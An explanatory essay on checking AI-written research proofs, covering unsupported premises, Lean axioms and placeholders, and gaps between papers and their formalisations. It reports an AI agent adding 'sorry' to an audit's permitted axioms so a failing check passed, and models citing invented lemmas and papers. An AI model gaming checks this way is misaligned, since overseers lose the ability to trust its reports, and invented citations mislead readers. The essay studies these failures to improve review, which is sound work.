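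Question 1, from the mathematics of quantum field theory, concerns the $\Phi^4_3$ measure $\mu$, a probability law for random fields on a three-dimensional box whose opposite faces are joined. These fields are so rough that they have no value at a single point, only averages over regions. Adding a fixed smooth function $\psi$, not identically zero, to each random field gives a new law $\mu_\psi$. Hairer asked whether $\mu_\psi$ is *equivalent* to $\mu$, meaning that the same events have probability zero under both.

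Shifting an ordinary random number by a constant can give an equivalent law or a *mutually singular* one, meaning that some event is certain under one law and has probability zero under the other. Adding 1 to a normally distributed number gives an equivalent law. Adding 2 to a number drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$ gives a law on $[2,3]$, which is mutually singular with the original law.

The *Gaussian free field* $\nu$ is a simpler law, without the interaction that gives $\Phi^4_3$ its name. By a theorem of Cameron and Martin, adding a smooth function to it gives an equivalent law $\nu_\psi$. In his comments, which Abouzaid and colleagues published with the solutions, Hairer describes AI answers that start from the premise that $\mu$ and $\nu$ are equivalent. With $\sim$ for "is equivalent to", the answer to the question then takes one line:

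$$\mu_\psi\sim\nu_\psi\sim\nu\sim\mu.$$

The first and last links use the premise, and the middle one uses the Cameron–Martin theorem. The logic is correct, but the premise is false in three dimensions, where the two laws are mutually singular. In two dimensions the laws are equivalent, so the same line would be a valid proof.

A reviewer who searches for the premise itself can catch this without being a specialist. *The $Φ^4_3$ measure via Girsanov's theorem* (Barashkov and Gubinelli, 2020) states in its abstract that the $\Phi^4_3$ measure is singular with respect to the Gaussian free field. The difficulty is noticing that the premise needs a source. One of the Gemini 2.5 Flash proofs that Banerjee and Bhattacharjee examined presents the same premise as "a fundamental result in constructive field theory", with no citation.

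A second Gemini proof of Question 1 claims as "standard" that the square and cube of the field, after the usual corrections for infinite terms, have well-defined averages under $\nu$. A short calculation shows that the cube doesn't. In three dimensions, the values of the free field at two points a small distance $r$ apart have a covariance of about $1/r$, up to a constant. For the corrected square it is about $1/r^2$, and for the corrected cube about $1/r^3$. For the averages to make sense, the total covariance over a small ball must be finite. The surface of a ball of radius $r$ grows like $r^2$, so the cube gives

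$$\int_0^1\frac{1}{r^3}\,r^2\,dr=\int_0^1\frac{dr}{r}=\infty,$$

while the same integral for the square is finite. In two dimensions, the covariance of the field grows only like $\log(1/r)$ and the cube causes no trouble. Hairer makes the same point about the cube when he explains why a tempting shortcut to the correct answer fails.

The third Gemini proof expands the corrected powers of $u+\psi$ as in ordinary algebra. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee object that this formula doesn't hold for $\Phi^4_3$ without further correction. Their objection is too strong, because Hairer and Peroni use the same expansion in their proof. They first remove the fine detail of the field beyond a level $N$, and the formula is correct at that stage. The argument depends on a second correction term, $9c_Nu$, where $c_N$ grows at least as fast as $\log N$. Replacing $u$ by $u+\psi$ leaves an extra $9c_N\psi$. Hairer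 and Peroni take the corrected cube together with this correction term, average it against $\psi$ and divide by $(\log N)^\gamma$, for some $\gamma$ between $\tfrac12$ and 1. The result tends to zero with probability 1 for a field drawn from $\mu$, but the extra term makes it grow without limit for the shifted field. So the event "the result tends to zero" has probability 1 under $\mu$ and 0 under $\mu_\psi$, which proves that the two laws are mutually singular.

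Another boundary example is an interaction of strength zero. In this case, $\mu$ is the free field and the answer to the question changes to yes, so any proof that the laws are singular must use the interaction somewhere. Hairer and Peroni's proof does, since the second correction comes from the interaction. OpenAI excludes the zero-strength case at the start of its answer to Question 1, and Hairer and Peroni also exclude it.

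### Question 2: a theorem outside its setting

Question 2 is about integrals over the group of invertible $n\times n$ matrices with entries in a number system such as the $p$-adic numbers. Each integral combines a function $W$ from a family $\Pi$ with a function $V$ from a family $\pi$. Nelson fixed $\Pi$ and asked whether it contains a single $W$ such that, for every suitable $\pi$, some $V$ makes

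$$\int W\!\left(\begin{pmatrix}g&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}u_Q\right)V(g)\,|\det g|^{s-\frac12}\,dg$$

finite and non-zero for every complex number $s$. The matrix $u_Q$ is the identity matrix with one extra entry $Q$, which depends on $\pi$. The answer is yes.

Jacquet, Piatetski-Shapiro and Shalika developed a classical theory of the integral without $u_Q$. One Gemini proof applies their formula as if $u_Q$ made no difference. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee classify this error as applying a real theorem outside its hypotheses, because $u_Q$ is central to the question.

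An author could try to defend the citation by noting that multiplying $W$ by $u_Q$ gives another function from the same family, to which the classical theory applies. For each $\pi$, the theory then supplies a new function and a $V$ that work together. But to get $W$ back, the author has to undo the multiplication by $u_Q$, so $W$ depends on $Q$ and therefore on $\pi$. Like some of the February answers, this solves only the easier problem. Even when a theorem's hypotheses can be met, the reviewer has to compare its conclusion with what the proof needs.

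The "no" answer in the other Gemini proof is based on the poles of a certain function associated with the integrals, which are places where the function becomes infinite. This misinterprets the poles, which show that some choices of $W$ and $V$ give an infinite value, not that all of them do. Similarly, most functions of the form $p(x)/(1-x)$, where $p$ is a polynomial, become infinite at $x=1$, but choosing $p(x)=1-x$ gives the constant 1. Nelson's proof gives a choice of $W$ and $V$ for which the integral has the same non-zero value for every $s$.

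ChatGPT 5.2 Pro came closer in February. Its best attempt found a suitable $W$ and, like Nelson's proof, reduced the question to finding a $V$ for which a simpler integral isn't zero. It then tried to choose $V$ so that the function inside the integral is constant wherever it isn't zero, which would make the result obvious. It cited a "standard Howe-vector existence result" for this.

Nelson tested the plan with $n=1$, where the matrices are single numbers. In this case $V$ has to be a multiple of a *character*, a function that turns products into products and is never zero. The integral then becomes what number theorists call a Gauss sum. One example, up to a constant factor, is

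$$e^{2\pi i/5}-e^{4\pi i/5}-e^{6\pi i/5}+e^{8\pi i/5}=\sqrt5.$$

The signs come from $V$. The four terms are different complex numbers, so the integrand isn't constant, although the total isn't zero. The conclusion the attempt needed is true in this case, but the reason given for it is wrong.

For larger $n$, multiplying a matrix by a suitable number changes $V$ only by a factor that is never zero, so $V$ can't vanish in as many places as the plan requires. Nelson then looked for the first line in the text that made $V$ vanish too often, and found it was the "standard" result, which requires something that is never true. A non-specialist who learned what $V$ looks like for $n=1$ could have used the same method with that case alone.

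### Question 5: invented and transplanted lemmas

Question 5, by Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University, belongs to equivariant homotopy theory, which studies objects called spectra that have the symmetries of a finite group. Operations called *transfers* carry information from a smaller subgroup to a larger one. All transfers exist in the standard theory, but Blumberg asked about versions in which some are missing. The task was to adapt the slice filtration, a way of sorting spectra, to these versions and to prove a test for where a spectrum falls in it.

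Hill and Yarnall had proved such a test for the standard theory. Blumberg's proof, with Michael Hill and Tyler Lawson, closely follows the outline of theirs, as did the best AI answers. Reusing an older proof is therefore not a fault here, but the reviewer has to check whether each borrowed step uses a transfer that the new setting lacks.

According to Blumberg, the best answers stated the definition and the test essentially correctly, but their proofs were partly sketchy or garbled. ChatGPT's answer passed quickly over what the new setting requires, so some of its later statements lacked hypotheses. It also used "geometric objects", a notion from Hill and Yarnall's paper, without defining it. Other runs were worse. Some cited nonexistent lemmas from a well-known paper by Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel, and one invented an entire paper. Some made false claims about which spectra the tom Dieck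 splitting theorem applies to.

A transplanted lemma is harder to catch than an invented one, because a reviewer who opens the cited paper will find it there, word for word, with a correct proof. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, Emily Riehl of Johns Hopkins University gave another example in 2025. Every model she had asked assumed that the theory of *idempotents*, operations that have the same effect when applied twice as when applied once, carries over unchanged from ordinary categories to "weak infinite-dimensional" ones, which experts in her field know is false. She doesn't name the models, and they are now more than a year old, but the mistake is natural because both theories use the word "idempotent."

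### An audit of unsupported premises

Of the eight Gemini proofs, three are for Question 1, three for Question 5, and two for Question 2. After finding the unsupported premises by hand, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee tested whether a program could find them too.

| Proof | Unsupported premise | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1, first | $\mu$ is equivalent to the free field | Caught |
| Question 1, second | The corrected powers of the field have well-defined averages | Caught |
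| Question 1, third | The expansion of $u+\psi$ needs no further correction | Missed |
| Question 2, first | The classical theory covers the integral with $u_Q$ | Missed |
| Question 2, second | A pole rules out a finite integral | Caught |
| Question 5, first and third | Results from the standard theory hold without all the transfers | Missed in both |
| Question 5, second | The result follows from the definition and a "standard argument" | Caught |

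The program first searches for phrases such as "well-known", "clearly" and "standard argument". It passes each sentence it finds to a second model, with 300 characters of the surrounding text. This model checks whether the sentence makes, without proof or citation, a non-trivial claim that the argument depends on. The search found six sentences. The second model confirmed five of them, which came from four proofs, and crashed on the sixth. All five matched faults found in the manual reading.

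The four proofs that the program missed contain no such phrase where they go wrong. They apply a theorem or a calculation in a setting where it fails. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee suggest adding a step that checks the hypotheses of each named theorem, and think it would have caught three of the four, but they did not build it. Building it would mean automating the third step of the procedure above, which is much harder than searching for phrases.

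A second program, which checked citations, was less informative. It extracted 22 references, matched 16 to papers on arXiv and left six for a person to look up. None was confirmed to be invented. But the program accepted a match if just one author's surname agreed, so it passed a reference that gave Ravenel the wrong initials and wrongly matched another to a paper on gravitational waves.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee argue from these results that giving a model access to the literature would stop invented citations but not unsupported premises, because a premise without a citation gives the model nothing to look up. This is true if the model looks up only what it cites. But a search for the false premise in Question 1 quickly finds a paper that contradicts it, so access to the literature could help with unsupported premises if the system also looked up its uncited claims.

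The sample is too small to show how reliable the detector is. A detector whose alarms are right only 55% of the time would still get all five right in about 5% of such tests. All eight proofs were wrong, so the test could not measure false alarms on correct proofs. In correct proofs, words such as "standard" often introduce a claim that the author supports elsewhere, possibly more than 300 characters away. The two models come from the same family and may share blind spots. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee chose the three questions because First Proof's mathematicians had already reported such faults in them, and only one person did the reading by hand.

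The result "eight out of eight" is also less informative than it seems. The definition of an unsupported premise includes a true theorem applied in the wrong setting and a calculation carried over from a different setting. This definition is so broad that a wrong proof will have an unsupported premise unless its mistake is purely one of logic or arithmetic.

### Whether the two layers are separate

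Because that definition is so broad, one could object to dividing the check into layers. If an argument fails to prove its conclusion, it has a false premise or an invalid inference. A misused concept always produces one or the other, so a careful enough structural check would find it, and there would be no second layer.

The second "proof" about limits supports the objection. If we read its middle sentence as a claim about pointwise convergence, the premise is false. If we read it as the uniform limit theorem, the premise is true, but the conclusion does not follow from it. The same mistake appears in the earlier "proof" as a reversal of quantifiers, because its author worked from the definition of convergence instead of citing a theorem. So the layer in which a reviewer finds a fault depends partly on how much the author wrote out.

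The objection is right about the logic of proofs, but checking each layer still requires different knowledge. Someone who has never heard of the $\Phi^4_3$ measure can follow the chain $\mu_\psi\sim\nu_\psi\sim\nu\sim\mu$ and see that two of its three links depend on the same uncited premise. They can then look up that one precise statement or ask a specialist about it. A reviewer who started with the concepts would have to learn about every object in the proof before finding out which ones matter.

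Checking the logical structure first saves specialists less effort. Hairer presumably recognised the false premise on sight, without tracing what depended on it. Some proofs also have a structure that nobody can follow without understanding the concepts. Sucharit Sarkar of UCLA built his June problem around a newly defined geometric object. He wrote beforehand that the challenge was "comprehending" the definition, and that the object's properties are fairly easy to deduce after that. A reviewer of an answer to his problem therefore has to begin with the definition.

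## What a proof assistant settles and what it leaves to the reader

Until recently, formalising a research proof took too long for most authors. Cook, in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, recalls a 2005 estimate that a person needs about 40 hours to formalise one page of an undergraduate textbook. Assuming that a page of research takes 20 times as long, he calculates that a 166-page paper would take 132,800 hours. In September 2026 OpenAI formalised the result of a paper of that length in 17 hours. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the first is hours of human work and the second is elapsed time for a system that can run many agents at once. AI-written proofs now often come with a Lean version, so a reviewer has to know how much of the checking it replaces.

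### What the kernel checks

A theorem in Lean has a name, a list of hypotheses, a conclusion and a proof. Here is one way to write the theorem that $x^3-x^2-x+1\ge 0$ whenever $x\ge -1$:

```lean
theorem p_nonneg (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h1 : 0 ≤ x + 1 := by linarith
  have h2 : 0 ≤ (x + 1) * (x - 1)^2 := mul_nonneg h1 (sq_nonneg (x - 1))
  nlinarith [h2]
```

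The brackets in the first line contain the hypotheses that $x$ is a real number and that $-1\le x$. The conclusion is on the second line, and everything after `:=` is the proof. Both $x+1$ and $(x-1)^2$ are at least zero, so their product is too, and Lean confirms that this product equals the polynomial.

Words such as `linarith` call *tactics*, programs that search for the details of a step. Lean uses their results to build a *proof term*, a complete record of the derivation. In Lean's logic, every statement is a *type*, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. The *kernel*, a small program at the centre of Lean, works out the type of the proof term and checks that it matches the statement. It applies the same rules whether a person, a tactic or an AI system produced the term, so a mistake by any of them should produce an error message.

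The kernel does most of the structural check. Lean rejects a proof that omits a case, uses an assumption outside its scope or is circular. The false proof about limits would fail at the line that chooses a single $N$ for all points.

The proof assistant also does some of the conceptual checking. An author who cites the uniform limit theorem from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, has to prove that the convergence is uniform. An invented lemma isn't in the library, so the author has to prove it or openly assume it.

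### Axioms and placeholders

An *axiom* in Lean is a statement that a file may use without proof. Most mathematics in Lean depends on three standard ones:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: when a construction groups related objects together, related objects become equal.
- `Classical.choice`: one can pick an element from any collection known to be non-empty.

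*Less Is Harder Than More* (2026) gives a typical inventory, in which 154 of the paper's 175 theorems and definitions depend on all three axioms, ten depend on one or two, and eleven depend on none.

Authors can add their own axioms, and *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) explains that Lean then lets them use these axioms like proved theorems. The keyword `sorry` works in the same way, closing any open step with a built-in axiom, `sorryAx`, from which every statement follows. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) points out that the kernel can't distinguish an axiom with a mathematical justification from a stand-in for a missing proof, so it accepts the result. A file that contains `sorry` therefore still compiles, although Lean prints a warning.

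A placeholder can stand for a false claim. In another experiment, Cook asked Anthropic's model Claude for a Lean proof about partial fractions, which split a fraction such as $\tfrac56$ into $\tfrac12+\tfrac13$. After eleven rounds he had a proof with five sections marked "sorry". According to the theorem, every fraction over a *principal ideal domain* splits into a sum of fractions whose denominators are powers of primes. The integers are a principal ideal domain, and so are the rational numbers, which have no primes because every non-zero rational divides every other. The only possible sum over the rationals is therefore the empty one, which equals 0, so the number 1 is a counterexample. Since the theorem is false as stated, nobody could have filled in all the placeholders. One of them stands for the false claim that any number divisible by a given prime is 0.

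A reviewer can list the axioms a theorem relies on by typing `#print axioms` followed by the theorem's name. *Mapping Uncharted Symmetries* (2026) explains that `sorryAx` in the output means there is a placeholder in the proof or in something it uses. Some computational proofs also list axioms that require trusting Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. *Mapping Uncharted Symmetries* treats these as harmless, but *Binary Belief Propagation Fixed Points* (2026) is stricter. Its automatic audit covers 6,709 declarations and fails if any uses an axiom beyond the standard three. The audit doesn't cover every file in the repository, so a reviewer should check that it covers the theorem in question.

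Searching the files for the word "sorry" is less reliable, because it can flag harmless uses and miss real dependencies. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a file that sets a theorem as a challenge may contain the word on purpose, while the metadata for OpenAI's ten main results from August list no placeholders. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) checks each match by hand to rule out such false alarms.

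Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, found many such cases. They combined a search method with DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a small model specialised in Lean, and gave it 128 attempts at each of 659 competition problems. For 44 problems, it produced proofs that compiled and passed the usual search for "sorry". Running `#print axioms` showed that 19 of these depended on `sorryAx`, which left 25 solved problems. Without the search method, 8 of the same model's 18 apparent solutions failed this check. Two other models had no such failures in any of the tests, so the problem seems specific to DeepSeek's model, and these results are little guide to how often current systems leave placeholders. Still, the check takes only one line, so there is no reason to skip it.

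An AI agent with access to the audit can also weaken it. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a large project in which agents formalised a theorem from quantum computing. During an automated repair, one agent added "sorry" to the list of permitted axioms so that a failing check would pass. Another audit detected the change fourteen minutes later. This was the only recorded case in the project, but it is a good reason for reviewers to run the command themselves.

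Earlier in the same project, the researchers had turned an unproved premise into an explicit hypothesis of the theorem. This is honest, but the list of axioms does not include hypotheses. If a theorem has the form "if $H$, then $T$" and $H$ is the hard part, the list can show no problem even though $H$ is unproved. So the reviewer has to read the hypotheses too.

### The formal, published and advertised theorems

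Once the reviewer has accepted the axioms, the main question left is the conceptual one of whether the formal statement and its definitions mean the same as those in the paper. If somebody formalises the false claim about limits but defines "converges" as uniform convergence, Lean will accept a proof of a theorem that, when put into English, still reads like the false claim. The reviewer has to read the definition to find the fault.

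How much a reader has to check depends more on the statement than on the proof. According to *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026), Anthropic has overtaken Kevin Buzzard's project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, with a proof that runs to 13 million lines of Lean. Nobody will read them all, but the theorem states only that $a^n+b^n=c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n>2$, and a reader can check a formal version of that in a minute. The statement of a theorem about fluids is harder to check because it needs definitions of a smooth flow, its pressure, energy and so on, any of which could be slightly wrong.

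On Lean's public leaderboard for formalisation, people review each new problem before it enters the benchmark, and a program called comparator verifies the solutions.

Sienicki and Sienicki separate three things that an announcement may conflate: the proposition in Lean, the theorem in the manuscript, and the achievement that the announcement attributes to the theorem. A Lean certificate doesn't settle whether the proposition matches the theorem or whether the theorem matches the achievement. The first comparison requires checking whether the two statements mean the same thing, and the second also involves the theorem's scope, its novelty and who deserves credit.

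One of OpenAI's August results shows why the distinction matters. Connes's rigidity conjecture is, roughly, that certain infinite groups are determined by algebras of operators built from them. OpenAI's formal theorem is that an infinite family of different groups shares the same algebra. A single pair would be enough to refute the conjecture, and Sienicki and Sienicki report that another mathematician, Zhou, found one independently. Zhou's result supports the advertised conclusion that the conjecture is false, but it doesn't confirm OpenAI's stronger theorem. Given Zhou's pair, the conjecture would still be false even if there were a mistake in OpenAI's infinite family.

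A claim to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem can sound larger than the theorem behind it. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids such as water and air, and the prize problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) explains that the problem has several versions. OpenAI announced in September that its system had proved that a flow can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, said that the problem "has apparently been settled". But most people use "the Navier–Stokes problem" to mean the version without such a force, which OpenAI's theorem doesn't cover. When Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote, mathematicians were still checking the 166-page paper and whether the Lean statement matched the paper's claim.

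### A valid translation of a false proof

Even if the formal and published theorems match, their proofs may differ. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate this with the polynomial $p(x)=x^3-x^2-x+1$. They wrote a deliberately faulty proof that $p(x)\ge 0$ for $x\ge -1$. It says that the roots are $-1$, counted twice, and 1, counted once, and concludes that

$$p(x)=(x-1)(x+1)^2\ge 0,$$

because both factors are non-negative for $x\ge -1$.

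The factorisation fails at $x=0$, where the left side is 1 and the right side is $-1$. The reason given for the inequality also fails there, because the factor $x-1$ is negative. The correct factorisation is $(x-1)^2(x+1)$.

A user gave the faulty proof to ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, and asked it to formalise the argument in Lean so that it compiled. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof with the correct multiplicities. The theorem is true, but the original proof is still wrong. Someone who learned only that "the formalisation compiled" could easily conclude that the original proof was correct.

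In a second example the written proof is correct and the Lean proof takes a different route. The theorem is that if $A$ is a symmetric matrix of real numbers, the diagonal entries of $A^2$ have a non-negative sum. The written proof first changes coordinates so that $A$ has entries only on its diagonal, and then the sum is $\lambda_1^2+\dots+\lambda_n^2$. The Lean proof leaves $A$ as it is and uses the symmetry directly:

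$$\sum_{i,j}a_{ij}a_{ji}=\sum_{i,j}a_{ij}^2\ge 0.$$

This is shorter and arguably better, but it doesn't test the change of coordinates.

The usual procedure makes such substitutions likely. The AI system receives a formal statement and a written proof, drafts a Lean proof, and revises the draft until Lean accepts it, whether or not the result follows the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by finding a different one. Sun's reviewing agent, by contrast, is not allowed to replace the author's argument.

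A Lean proof is excellent evidence that a theorem is true, provided the Lean statement expresses the theorem correctly. But it may be no evidence that the accompanying text is a proof, beyond confirming that the text's conclusion is true.

### Two estimates in the Navier–Stokes proof

Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations with its Lean files. They describe two places where the two differ.

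The first concerns a smooth function $F$ on a *torus*, a square with its opposite edges joined, whose average is zero. Lemma 8.6 of the paper looks for the function $N^{-1}F$ whose rate of change in a certain fixed direction is $F$. If $\|G\|_r$ is the largest size of any derivative of $G$ up to order $r$, the paper and the Lean code prove, in effect, these bounds:

$$\text{paper: }\ \|N^{-1}F\|_m\le C_m\|F\|_{m+4},\qquad\quad \text{Lean: }\ \|N^{-1}F\|_m\le K_m\|F\|_{m+5}.$$

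The paper's bound is stronger because it uses one derivative fewer of $F$. Its argument is short enough to follow here. A function on the torus is a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers $k$. Finding $N^{-1}F$ can enlarge the wave $k$ by a factor of about $1+|k|$, by an earlier bound in the paper. Taking $m$ derivatives enlarges it by about $(1+|k|)^m$. But if $m+4$ derivatives of $F$ are bounded, the wave $k$ in $F$ has size at most about $(1+|k|)^{-(m+4)}$. Its contribution is therefore at most a constant times

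$$(1+|k|)\,(1+|k|)^m\,(1+|k|)^{-(m+4)}=(1+|k|)^{-3}.$$

The number of pairs $k$ at distance about $n$ from the origin grows like $n$, so the total behaves like the sum of $n\cdot n^{-3}=1/n^2$, which is finite. With only $m+3$ derivatives, the total would behave like the sum of $1/n$, which is infinite. The Lean proof sums its terms less efficiently and uses $m+5$ derivatives.

The difference looks harmless. The paper's stronger bound appears correct, given the earlier bound on the factor $1+|k|$, and the Lean proof of the final theorem needs only the weaker one. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the bound with $m+4$ derivatives can't cite the Lean proof for it.

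The second difference goes deeper. In Lemma 10.5 the paper takes two solutions of the same problem and shows that their velocities are equal. Let $w$ be the difference between the velocities, $\pi$ the difference between the pressures, and $\chi_R$ a function that equals 1 within distance $R$ of the origin and falls smoothly to 0 further out. The proof needs a bound on the integral of $\pi\,w\cdot\nabla\chi_R$. Multiplied out, the paper's bound is

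$$C_T\left(\frac{\sqrt{B_R}+B_R\sqrt{B_R}}{R}+\frac{B_R^{3/4}}{R^{7/4}}\right),$$

and in the Lean code it is

$$C_T\left(\frac{(1+\sqrt{B_R})(1+R\,A_R)}{R^2}+\frac{B_R^{3/4}}{R^{7/4}}\right).$$

Here $C_T$ doesn't depend on $R$, $B_R$ measures the size of $w$ in the region, and $A_R$ measures how quickly $w$ varies there. The paper shows how to bound $B_R$ in terms of $A_R$ but not the reverse, so a reader can't derive the paper's bound from the one in Lean.

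The extra quantity comes from a different argument. The pressure depends on the velocities through operators called Riesz transforms. The paper cites a theorem that bounds these operators for one way of measuring size. The Lean proof uses a short calculation with waves to bound them for a simpler measure, then returns to the measure it needs through an inequality involving the derivative of $w$. A likely reason is that a paper can cite the harder theorem, whereas someone would have to prove it in Lean. The Lean version is also stronger in one respect, because it holds at every time and the paper's only at almost every time.

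Bastounis and colleagues call both cases mistranslations. The word fits if the aim was to formalise the paper's argument. But OpenAI's repository describes its contents as formalisations of the "results presented in" the papers, and a different proof of the same result fits that description. Bastounis and colleagues state that they make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, but argue that the written proof still needs the same peer review as any other.

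According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Hansen thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution to the problem but differs from the accompanying paper. The two sides therefore disagree little about the mathematics. If there are two proofs, Lean has checked one, and the 166-page paper that people will read contains the other. Buzzard told a meeting of mathematicians in London in October that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

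### How hard faithful translation is

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about the limits of automatic translation. Imagine a textbook that lists polynomials $p_0,p_1,p_2,\dots$ with whole-number coefficients. The textbook picks one, $p_e$, and defines $n_e$ as the smallest natural number $n$ for which

$$p_e(n,x_1,\dots,x_k)=0$$

has no solution in natural numbers $x_1,\dots,x_k$. It then sets $r_e=1/(n_e+1)$ and remarks that $(r_e+1)^2=r_e^2+2r_e+1$.

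The identity is trivial for any number, but the text assumes that $n_e$ exists. It doesn't exist for the polynomial $x_1+x_2-n$, because $x_1=n$, $x_2=0$ is always a solution. A natural Lean translation still compiles, because Mathlib's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 for the empty set. In Lean, $n_e$ is therefore 0, $r_e$ is 1, and the identity holds. A reviewer who doesn't know this convention would see nothing wrong.

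To translate the remark faithfully, a system must determine whether $n_e$ exists. By the theorem, no program can do this for every polynomial when $k$ is at least 9, even with an oracle that decides whether any given program stops on a given input. The proof uses a known encoding that gives each program a polynomial in nine unknowns, which has a solution for $n$ exactly when the program stops on input $n$. So $n_e$ exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. The oracle can check each input separately, but if the program stops on all of them, the search for an exception never ends.

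A second theorem adds more layers of "for every" and "there exists" to the definition of $n_e$, and each layer makes the question harder. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem", meaning any problem at a finite level of this hierarchy.

These theorems rule out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every text, but a particular text may still be easy to check. For example, one line was enough to show that $n_e$ doesn't exist for $x_1+x_2-n$. Similarly, mathematicians still prove theorems about whole numbers even though no program can decide the truth of every statement of arithmetic.

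The theorem concerns a translator that must always either produce a faithful translation or declare that none exists. A reviewer can also say that the author hasn't shown that $n_e$ exists. A careful author proves this before using $n_e$, and the translator can formalise that proof along with the rest. If the author gives no proof, the existence of $n_e$ is an unsupported premise, and the reviewer can report the gap without knowing whether $n_e$ exists.

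The theorems also don't explain what happened with the Navier–Stokes proof, because neither of the two estimates involves an object that might not exist. The differences more plausibly arose because the system could prove the result in any way Lean would accept.

### Comparing the text with the code

Some tools can help with the comparison. ChatGPT identified both Navier–Stokes differences in about three minutes each, and Bastounis and colleagues worked through the details. They named the estimate in their prompts and said they were already concerned about it, so this doesn't show that a model would avoid false alarms or find such differences without those hints.

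Relying on AI systems for the whole comparison has already gone badly once. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 textbooks into about 45,000 verified Lean declarations, with other AI systems doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote objections from a Lean forum. One user looked at a book for which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements, and could not find a formalised statement without a fatal error. These objections are individual comments, not a systematic audit, but all the declarations had passed Lean's checks.

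Another idea is to have a model translate the Lean proof back into English and compare that translation with the paper. Bastounis and colleagues object that the second translation may be unfaithful too. The comparison may still help find differences, as long as nobody treats agreement as proof that the Lean version is faithful.

Researchers can use examples with known answers to test automatic judges of whether a Lean statement matches the informal one. A dataset on Hugging Face pairs statements in ordinary mathematical language with Lean versions and gives each pair one of two labels. One pair, labelled "aligned", states the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Its Lean version has the placeholder "sorry" instead of a proof, which is acceptable because the label concerns only the statement.

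*Unit* (Coquand, 2026) presents a small proof checker, separate from Lean, that reports which definitions it had to *open*, or replace by their contents, to confirm each part of a proof. The reader compares this list with the places where "by definition" appears in the text. If the checker opened a definition that the text doesn't mention, the reader knows where to look. In one development, a single declaration caused 3,708 openings because it referred to the same groups in two different ways. Rewriting it in terms of one construction reduced the number to 447.

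Coquand acknowledges that an unexplained opening may be a technicality within the same argument, and that a matching report doesn't rule out a different argument or a mistranslated statement. The method also needs a written proof that is unusually explicit about its definitions, and a formal proof written for Unit.

For a Lean proof, the reviewer can reuse the dependency graph from the structural check. They label each lemma with the name of the Lean theorem that is supposed to correspond to it, then compare the two statements clause by clause. If the statements match, Lean has established the lemma, regardless of the proof in the text. If a lemma has no match, or only a weaker one like the bound with $m+5$ derivatives, the reviewer puts it back on the list of steps to reconstruct by hand.

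## AI systems as reviewers of proofs

When a lemma has no formal proof, the reviewer has to check the written argument and can ask another AI system to help. Some researchers already let AI systems decide whether a proof is correct. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of research-level theorems in theoretical computer science, accepts a proof if at least two of three separate runs of GPT-5.5 pass it. The paper reports that one author checked ten accepted proofs and found all ten correct. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if one in five accepted proofs were flawed, a sample of ten would still contain no flawed ones about 11% of the time.

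### Four ways to ask for a review

The simplest way to use a model as a reviewer is to give it the problem and the proof and ask for one overall verdict. In principle this covers both the structural and the conceptual check, but a bare "correct" doesn't show that the model did either. The verdict also depends heavily on the prompt. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) tested three prompts with a mid-sized Qwen model on 204 competition proofs, few of which were correct. With a general-purpose prompt, the model accepted almost every correct proof, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were correct. With a stricter prompt, 58% of the accepted proofs were correct, but the model rejected 13% of all the correct proofs.

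The reviewer can add a *rubric*, a list of points that a correct proof should contain, usually taken from a known solution. A rubric mainly tests structure, because it lists the steps the model should look for. A rubric helped the Qwen model little. With the third prompt, the share of correct proofs among those it accepted rose from 23% to 24%. A new theorem has no known solution to take a rubric from, so *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tests models without one.

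A third option is repeated voting, in which the reviewer runs the same prompt several times and either takes the majority verdict or accepts the proof only if every run accepts it. This tests the same layers as a single verdict and can only even out differences between runs.

Finally, researchers can train a verifier to critique proofs and point out faulty steps, using proofs that experts have marked. The verifier can check logical structure or the use of concepts, depending on which faults the experts marked. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier on about 2,000 expert annotations and rewarded it when its critique agreed with the expert's. Most of the annotated proofs were flawed, which could have taught the verifier to reject everything, so the team added about 1,200 repaired proofs as correct examples.

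Training a model to judge proofs may not teach it to judge the mathematics. When Mahdavi and colleagues trained the Qwen model, the share of correct proofs among those it accepted rose from 23% to 54%. They also tested it on solutions to problems with known numerical answers, where a judge can't gain from recognising which model wrote a solution or how hard the problem is. The share of accepted solutions with the right answer rose only from 60% to 63% on this test, which is within the normal variation between runs. They suspect the model mostly learned to notice missing justifications and other faults of style.

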